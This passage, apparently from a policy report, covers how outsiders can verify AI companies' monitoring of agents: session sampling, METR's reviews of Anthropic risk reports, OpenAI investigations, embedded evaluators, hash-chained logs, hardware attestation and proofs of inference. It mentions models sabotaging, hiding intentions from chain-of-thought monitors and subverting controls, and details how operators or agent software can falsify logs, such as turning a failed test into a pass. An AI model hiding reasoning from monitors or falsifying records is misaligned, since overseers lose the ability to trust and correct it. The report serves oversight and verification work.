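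Interviews help explain such decisions and can reveal systems that the documents leave out. However, employees may misremember or may not want to contradict their employer.

A verifier can establish coverage and response times from a sample of raw logs. The sample is much less useful for estimating the miss rate, because harmful actions are so rare that a random sample will usually contain none.

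The verifier has to test the monitor directly to measure its miss rate or its resistance to manipulation. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 a tester with three weeks of access to Anthropic's internal monitoring found weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed and none of which severely undermined the company's main claims.

### How many sessions to check

Suppose 1% of a firm's sessions never reach the monitor, and a verifier wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Each randomly drawn session has a 99% chance of being a monitored one, so the chance that all n are monitored is 0.99ⁿ. The verifier needs

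1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means drawing 299 sessions. The size of the firm makes little difference. A firm with only 2,000 sessions would require 277 draws, and one with two million would require 299. The required precision matters far more, since finding a gap of 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 draws.

The list of sessions must come from somewhere other than the operator. If the operator compiles it from the monitor's own records, every session on it will have a verdict, so the verifier won't find any that the monitor missed, however many they sample. If the operator rents its model, the provider's billing records could supply the list. If it runs its own models, the verifier needs direct access to the systems that run them, or evidence that doesn't rely on the operator's word.

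The verifier should also copy the monitor's verdicts before telling the operator which sessions are in the sample. Otherwise the operator could afterwards run the monitor on any sampled sessions that had no verdict. The two sides also have to agree in advance on what counts as monitored. A session shouldn't count if the monitor received only the tool names and none of the commands.

If all 299 sessions have verdicts, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of sessions go unmonitored. If one session lacks a verdict, the true share could plausibly be from 0.06% to 1.9%, by the same Wilson formula as for auto mode's misses. The reason for the missing verdict then matters more than the percentage, because the session may come from an agent that nobody connected to the monitor.

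A random sample can easily miss such an agent. If the agent accounts for one session in 1,000, it has a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 299 sessions. The verifier should therefore first compare the agents on the outside list with those the monitor knows about, then draw separate samples for the agents that could do the most damage.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some of the most detailed public outside reviews are of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. Monitoring is only part of that argument, but the reviews show what a verifier can learn from reading documents and asking questions.

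For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small team the full report and the version it planned to publish. It also shared a draft of its internal review, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. The passages it withheld from the public covered how it trains models and filters their training data, how its models differ, and the state of its internal research. METR found these redactions reasonable on balance and confirmed that the public version marked all of them, which nobody with only the public version could have checked.

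METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. One was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's chain of thought would look misleadingly innocent, such as training that had penalised it for writing about deception. A model trained that way might learn to keep its intentions out of the text that a monitor reads. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, which makes it riskier to give a false one. The answers aren't public.

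The checklist was most useful when METR followed up on the answers. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the original answer to internal miscommunication. So an operator can give a wrong answer without trying to mislead anyone, and a questionnaire without follow-up would have left this error uncorrected.

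METR wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately, but METR completed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. If one in ten employees knew of a problem and was willing to mention it, interviewing one randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% would require interviewing 29 randomly chosen employees.

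METR also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and Anthropic shared some evidence. METR considered running the monitors on its own collection of agent misbehaviour, but decided that those behaviours were too different from the ones the monitors were meant to detect. It recommended that Anthropic test the monitors on known incidents or on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The review therefore gives outsiders some assurance that evidence about error rates exists, but no independent measurement of those rates.

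The review's main limitation is that METR had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims. METR said so when the review came out, and added that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The review can still catch honest mistakes and weak arguments, and METR's objections fell from 23 in an earlier version to 12 in the final one, partly because Anthropic had addressed them. But a customer who suspects deliberate deception needs a different kind of check.

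For the review of March 2026, Anthropic showed METR five passages that it withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions. It withheld four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and little benefit for the public, although the company could have released some of the information in one passage. The private answers sometimes lowered METR's confidence. Anthropic disclosed that its experiments with one test of covert sabotage had methodological problems, so METR thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had unnoticed problems.

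In March, METR advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to closer to 100%. Testing only the monitor's accuracy wouldn't have revealed this gap in coverage.

METR has since reviewed other parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of a section on automated research, explained the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the operator changed in response to criticism.

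### Investigations inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave outside researchers much more raw material than Anthropic had given METR for its reviews, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had to answer seven questions about how the agents had behaved between June 26 and July 13. The agreement left out three things that someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's monitoring would want to know: whether the company's safeguards were effective, how well it had investigated the intrusion itself, and whether its planned repairs would be enough (Greenblatt 2026).

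The visit was meant to last two days. In its first report, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and in its second it pointed out gaps. OpenAI invited the team back after each report and eventually supplied a more complete set of transcripts. This is a good argument for letting verifiers return after they have studied what they received. Even then, METR had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts it hadn't seen from late June and early July contained no critical steps.

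In a separate exercise, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring directly. Each had one researcher at OpenAI for three weeks from July 21, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, at least one of which affected coverage. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Apollo, by contrast, retested auto mode after Anthropic's fixes.

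METR would like such investigations to become routine. It proposes that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally using independent researchers, The Decoder reports. The investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Tom's Guide also reported in October that METR was looking into Anthropic's own incidents.

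### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. Embedded evaluators, as the companies call them, can watch a monitor change from week to week, so they are well suited to checking whether an operator retests its monitor and reports changes, which a single visit can't establish.

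On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The arrangement covers incidents, risks and safety practices, so it is much broader than the terms OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation.

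METR is so far the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes the other two. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information than METR but may publish without approval. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

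OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors:

- METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, including whether models try to subvert controls during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
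- Transluce, which builds tools for analysing agents' behaviour, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will analyse the models' internals during training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, though it will also publish findings.

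OpenAI gives assessors access to some of its internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that this access falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. The criticism seems fair, because assessors who have to justify each request can ask only for systems they already know about, whereas an employee might come across an unmonitored one.

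By December 2026, both companies had signed up outside evaluators, but there were few results to judge. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one of them only five days after Anthropic announced the new access. If Apollo's four months began when OpenAI announced the pilot, they will end in March 2027.

Some security practitioners doubt that such small teams can do the job. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process behind them. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the material and to leave some things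 unreviewed.

He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but checking a specific claim about a monitor takes much less work. One person could examine a sample of 299 sessions in about 50 hours, at ten minutes per session. Six people could do that for several monitors a year and still have time for other tests, as long as they can choose what to check.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

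An evaluator that depends on the operator for income has a reason to be lenient. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses.

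Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists four conditions for evaluating the most advanced models: expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence. Accenture does not appear to meet the independence condition.

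An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the operator for access. In its Hugging Face report, METR admits it knew that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. It says this affected some decisions during drafting and negotiations over redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators admit this, but the same pressure presumably affects any evaluator that an operator can decline to invite back.

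The choice of cases can affect a verifier's findings as much as money can. If a monitor catches 250 of 300 harmful actions, the operator can make it look perfect by showing the verifier only 50 of the actions it caught. The verifier should therefore draw the sample of sessions and write the held-out test. The operator knows its systems best and can reasonably suggest further cases, but the verifier should report those results separately.

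Publication terms have varied widely, even for the same evaluator:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's report, October 2025 | The review, after Anthropic checked it for confidential information; Anthropic changed nothing |
| METR's review of Anthropic's report, March 2026 | The review, but Anthropic could veto it; METR reworded one minor point |
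| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face intrusion, August 2026 | The scope and terms of the work; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | A broad summary of a 61-page report; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Its own assessments; Anthropic can't veto them but can remove information in narrow, predefined categories |
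| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Two reports; OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Operators will always want to remove some details from a report, so the evaluator's right to comment on the removals is especially valuable. METR, for example, may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered. Readers can then tell whether the redactions affect the report's conclusions. Without that right, a report with its worst finding removed could look the same as one that never had such a finding.

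Apollo's agreement, which thezvi quotes, also bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep an employee's account of an ignored alert from ever reaching the public if no document supports it.

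### Why operators limit access

Anthropic says that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors and that others, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Reuters reported in October that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. These concerns are reasonable, particularly because several of the evaluators work with more than one company. METR, for instance, had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

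Evaluators can reduce this risk without giving up access. METR (2026) describes background checks, training in which staff practise deflecting sensitive questions, and a rule that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. In METR's March 2026 review, the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public had little influence on METR's conclusions. At least in that case, the public lost little through secrecy, although it has to trust METR's judgement on this.

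Most checks of a monitor don't require customers' prompts and files, which the operator has good reason to keep private. To measure coverage, the verifier has to match session identifiers and times. The operator can withhold the text unless it has to show that the monitor received complete records. Tests for missed harm and manipulation can use invented data. The verifier needs real text to measure false alarms on ordinary work or to look for harm that the monitor missed in real use. The operator's own employees' records could provide some of that text, but the monitor may perform differently on customers' work.

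Security is probably the hardest objection to answer, since every outsider with access gives attackers another possible way in. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents against it. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an organization that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target.

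OpenAI dealt with this in the summer test of its monitoring by keeping the material on its premises, where it escorted the evaluators and gave them devices that never left the building. This seems a better response to the risk than withholding the records, but an operator who controls the verifiers' computers could see which records they open and guess what they will ask for next. Verifiers who work this way should copy everything they might need at the start, so that the operator can't prepare particular records in advance.

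## Evidence that does not rest on the operator's word

Copying records early protects a verifier only from changes the operator makes after the copy. An operator that controls the agents, the logs and the monitor can leave out a bad session, rewrite a verdict, or submit for testing a better monitor than the one it uses.

It can also give a false picture by accident. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, with a separate log of everything the model had sent. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent's record lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent had rejected those calls, for instance because the model sent several at once, and had saved neither the calls nor the rejections.

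Reading the records more carefully doesn't help much. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and showed the originals and the altered copies to readers in separate sessions. The language model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

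A verifier therefore needs evidence that the operator can't produce or change alone. Four methods can supply some:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log with a published fingerprint | Nobody changed or deleted a record after publication | Whether the log was complete and true to begin with | Widespread for website certificates; prototypes for AI agents |
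| Attestation | A particular program ran on genuine hardware | Whether the program received every action and judged it correctly | Available on commercial processors; prototypes for monitors |
| Cryptographic proof of a model's output | A particular model produced this verdict from this input | Whether the input was complete and the verdict correct | Research, mostly on small models |
| Records held by a third party | An action passed through the third party's systems | Actions that took another route | Many providers keep them; researchers have tested them as evidence |

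None of these methods can show that a verdict was correct, and only third-party records help to show whether a log is complete.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

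Take a log of four records. An agent lists the branches on a server (r₁) and asks to delete two of them (r₂), the monitor allows it (r₃), and the agent deletes them (r₄). In a hash chain, each hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃), h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ r₄)

Here ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If the operator later changes r₃ from "allowed" to "blocked", h₃ and h₄ change too, so anyone who saved the original h₄ can detect the edit. But if only the operator has h₄, it can recalculate both hashes and present a chain without errors. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a chain and authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine. The paper states that only an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal a complete rewrite.

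In the same system, an operator can delete private data without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover a fingerprint of each request's content instead of the stored text. The operator can erase the text after a month and still prove what the system decided.

A hash chain is slow to check. To verify the first of a million records against the latest hash, an auditor has to recalculate the whole chain, which takes all the other records. A Merkle tree shortens this by combining hashes in pairs. For the same four records,

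a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃), d = H(r₄)

ab = H(a ‖ b), cd = H(c ‖ d)

root = H(ab ‖ cd)

To prove that r₃ is in the log, the operator gives the auditor r₃, d and ab. The auditor calculates c from r₃, then cd, then the root. If the result matches a root saved earlier, the log contained r₃ in exactly this form. The auditor doesn't have to see the other three records.

That proof took two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, a proof for one record among a million needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

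The auditor can also check that the operator has only added records. Suppose the auditor saved the root, ab, when the log had two records, and the log now has four. The operator sends cd, the hash covering the two new records. If H(ab ‖ cd) equals the new root, the first two records haven't changed.

### Publishing the fingerprint

The root protects the log only if outsiders have a copy. Certificate Transparency, a system for website certificates, is a model for this. A certificate confirms that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, so one issued to the wrong person can help that person impersonate the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs that accept certificates and return a signed timestamp for each. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. The system now covers billions of certificates,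 according to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for agents' actions.

An operator could likewise send the root of its log to customers and auditors every hour. This would help when sampling sessions, where the verifier had to copy the monitor's verdicts before naming the sample. Once the operator has published a root that covers the verdicts, it can't add a missing verdict without changing that root. It still has up to an hour to alter a record before publication, so a shorter interval gives better protection.

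A dishonest operator can show different versions of a log to different people. Laurie and colleagues say their protocol doesn't solve this problem, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Customers of the same operator can reduce the risk by comparing the roots they receive.

Several teams have built such logs for agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) groups records into Merkle trees and anchors them on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole session and adds a trusted timestamp. Both are prototypes. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that their own software could only add to, and one of those included a checksum.

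A seal also doesn't guarantee that a record is true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, another coding agent program, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* accordingly lists completeness as outside its goals.

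Certificate Transparency gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate, because a browser can refuse one that comes without proof that it is in a log. Agent logs mostly lack a similar incentive. A code server could create one by refusing an agent's deletion request unless it came with a receipt from the log. This check would not cover actions the agent can complete without another system, such as deleting a file on its own machine.

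### Attestation: which monitor is running

Attestation can help a verifier confirm that the monitor it tested is the one that produced the verdicts, which even a perfect log can't establish. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer where hardware isolation and memory encryption normally prevent the machine's administrator from reading or changing what happens inside.

When software starts in this environment, the hardware hashes it and signs the result, called a measurement, with a secret key. For large models, both the main processor and the graphics chip must take part. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor signs a measurement of the software and an NVIDIA chip reports on its own state. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the expected one.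 The verifier can also supply a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the signed statement, which prevents the operator from reusing an old one.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied this to safety tests of AI models. The model's owner sends the encrypted model into the environment and the auditor sends encrypted test cases, so neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. That statement goes into a public log. Later, each answer to a user comes with a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

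A verifier could use much the same procedure for a monitor:

1. The operator and the verifier agree on what counts as the monitor, including its model, instructions, threshold and code.
2. The verifier runs held-out cases on it in a trusted environment, and the hardware signs the monitor's hash together with the error rates.
3. In service, the hardware signs a statement for each verdict, covering the monitor's hash, the record it judged and the verdict.
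4. The verifier checks that the monitor's hash is the same in both kinds of statement.

Changing one word of the instructions would change the hash, but this check only detects changes to the parts that the hash covers. If the monitor reads its threshold from a settings file that isn't hashed, the operator could raise the threshold without changing the hash.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the closest prototype, which runs a publicly known guardrail and the developer's private agent inside a trusted environment. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the guardrail's software, which can also handle tool calls. With each response, the user gets a signed statement that the guardrail ran. The developer could still run other agents without the guardrail, and a user who sees only the signed responses wouldn't know.

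If a firm rents its monitor's model, an attestation of the firm's own server doesn't cover the model, which runs on the provider's server. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares trusted environments, cryptographic proofs and repeated execution, and finds none of them sufficient for today's agents that use a model through an online service. The model's provider would have to take part in the verification.

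### The cost and security of attestation

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in a trusted environment on Amazon's cloud. The environment had no graphics chip, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Running it there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with the graphics chip and leaves out the cost of the trusted environment. They expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on graphics chips that support attestation. That might be affordable for testing a monitor, but probably not for running one on every action.

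The verifier also has to trust the hardware's maker and the physical security of the machine. Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to keep out physical attackers. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that Daniel Genkin's research has since revealed major vulnerabilities in trusted environments. A signature made with a stolen key looks as valid as a genuine one, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

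These attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer mainly worries about outsiders and the cloud company's staff, but the verifier of a monitor may distrust the operator itself. An operator that owns the machine has full physical access to it, so an attestation from a machine in another company's data centre is better evidence. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to trust, but a single broken system could then leak the model and the test.

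In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over TRACE, an open specification for hardware-signed records of which software, policies and tools an agent used. The confidential computing company OPAQUE developed the specification with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library in ten weeks. That shows interest, but developers and automated systems may download a library many times without using it in a product.

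### Proving a verdict mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip. It lets an operator prove, without revealing the model's weights, that a particular model produced a verdict from a particular record. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the operator to specific weights, and then expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations. The proof shows that all the equations hold.

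Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which means adding up many products. A method called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a million terms take about 20 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the operator has to give a consistent answer, which is almost impossible if the claimed total is wrong. For other functions in the model, the operator proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs.

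Such a proof is fast to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a proving time of 803 seconds on one data-centre graphics chip for a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Generating text normally takes one pass per token, and *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer at this rate would take about 18 days.

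*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this repetition by proving the whole answer at once. It reaches about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3 model, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Both models are tiny by current standards, with fewer than 300 million parameters. Xia and colleagues also list a claim by the company Attestable that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. If true, this would greatly change the economics, but the source is the company's own blog post and nobody has peer-reviewed the claim.

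Proving a monitor's verdict can take much less computation than proving an ordinary answer, because the fast stage of a monitor like auto mode outputs only one token. With a 13-billion-parameter monitor and records of up to 2,048 tokens, proving one verdict would mean proving a single pass through the model, which would take about 13 minutes. Proving all 100,000 of the example firm's daily verdicts would still require about 930 graphics chips running around the clock.

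Proving a sample of the verdicts is more realistic. The firm could publish a fingerprint of all its verdicts and let the verifier choose 299 of them at random. The proofs would take one chip 299 × 803 seconds, or just under three days. If 1% of the verdicts came from a different model, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Xia and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a provider commits to its calculations as it makes them and proves only some of them later. However, current monitors may run on much larger models, and their proofs would take longer.

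Faster checks give up some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check in which the operator commits to the values inside the model as it runs, then reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation. Because the verifier sees only part of the calculation, an operator who cheats elsewhere may escape detection.

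A full proof has limits too. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one and still produce a valid proof. A verifier can address this by testing the monitor whose weights match the commitment, since its measured miss rate matters more than its size. But no proof can fix a monitor that is wrong, because, as *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) notes, a model can carry out its computation correctly and still give a false answer.

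### Records held by someone else

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that an operator's own log can never establish a claim about every action. For example, a person might have approved every email an agent sent in a month, or the agent might have sent one more email without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same conclusion in both and will be wrong in one. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they cover only what the operator submitted.

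Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm whose agent log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which handles all external email, shows four. The extra email doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule, since a person may have used the same account. Settling this would require the gateway to record which program sent each message.

One unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approved them all. Supporting the claim requires a record of every email, made by a system the agent can't bypass, and a matching approval for each.

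Who counts as a third party depends on who is checking the evidence. Zhao and colleagues treat a gateway run by another team in the same firm as independent, which is reasonable for an internal auditor. A customer who doubts the whole firm needs records from outside it, such as those of a cloud company or an email recipient. Model providers also keep useful records, but these are not independent when Anthropic or OpenAI monitors its own agents, because the provider is also the operator.

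To test how much a separate record can reveal, Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between each agent and its model, the processes the agent started, and the files it changed. They fixed the rules for comparing this log with the agent's record before starting 84 runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

The model's provider had also stored all 708 calls from those runs, and its copies matched the researchers' log exactly. So the provider's records would have exposed the same alterations even if the operator had controlled the separate log. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes and used only one provider, so matching a large firm's records would be considerably harder.

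A provider's copy of the model traffic can be accurate and still contain false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had the agent's software change a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the traffic log contained the false result. The process log recorded the original failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A verifier should therefore seek records of what the agent did as well as what its model read and wrote.

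The verifier should get these records directly from the third party, or at least signed by it, so that the operator can't edit them unnoticed. The records may contain other people's data, and the third party may delete them after a few weeks. Access is easiest to arrange in the contract between operator and customer, before any dispute arises.

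## What laws, standards and voluntary agreements require

A contract gives a verifier access only if the operator agrees to it, and many customers are too small to insist. A law could require every operator to allow the same checks. This section covers whether current rules require a monitor, whether anyone has to keep logs and for how long, whether an outsider has to test the monitor, and whether anyone has to publish anything.

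The table covers the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, laws in three US states, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. In the AI Act, "high-risk" systems are mainly those for sensitive uses such as hiring and lending, and models with "systemic risk" are the most capable general-purpose ones.

| Instrument | Must a monitor exist? | Must logs be kept? | Must an outsider test the monitor? | Must anything be published? |
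|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Human oversight and monitoring after sale, but not an AI monitor | Yes, for at least six months | No; most providers assess themselves | An entry in an EU database for most sensitive uses |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk (Commission powers since August 2026) | Not specifically; providers must reduce serious risks | No set period for agent logs | No, but the Commission may evaluate the model | A summary of training data |
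| EU code of practice (voluntary) | One option among several | Safety documents for ten years; no set period for agent logs | Often for the model, not specifically for the monitor | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Not specifically | The audit report, not agent logs | No; the annual audit covers the safety framework | Framework, model reports, redacted audit report |
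| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not specifically | No set period for agent logs | No | Framework and model reports |
| California SB 813 (from January 2027) | No | No | No; it sets up a voluntary scheme | Nothing by developers |
| California AB 1405 (registration from January 2029) | No | Auditors keep their evidence for ten years | No; it regulates auditors | Auditors' registration details |
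| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes | No | Yes | No audit results |

So the only instrument here that directly asks an outsider to check the monitoring is one that nobody can enforce.

### The European Union

Whether the AI Act's strictest duties apply to an agent depends on what it is for. An agent that decides whether a person gets a loan is high-risk, while one that deletes code branches normally isn't, even if it could do more damage. The duties for sensitive uses such as lending now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

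Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Microsoft keeps session data in Defender for only 30 days, so a bank might have to copy that data elsewhere. The Act doesn't list the fields an agent's log must contain. OpenTelemetry's defaults would record only that an agent used the shell, which seems too little for Article 12's purpose, but no court has ruled on this.

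Article 14 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can oversee it, override it, stop it and remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. An AI monitor can help them but can't take their place. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, which the provider could do with or without an AI monitor. Article 15 requires the provider to declare how accurate the system is, but doesn't separately require the error rates of a monitor that watches it.

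Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to examine a monitor that a provider relied on to reduce the risk, but the Act doesn't require it to.

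The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard. Signatories should bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. These evaluators assess the model's risks and may test how well its safeguards work, but the code sets no maximum miss rate for monitors.

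### What the Illinois audit covers

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It would not apply to the example firm in this report, which only runs agents.

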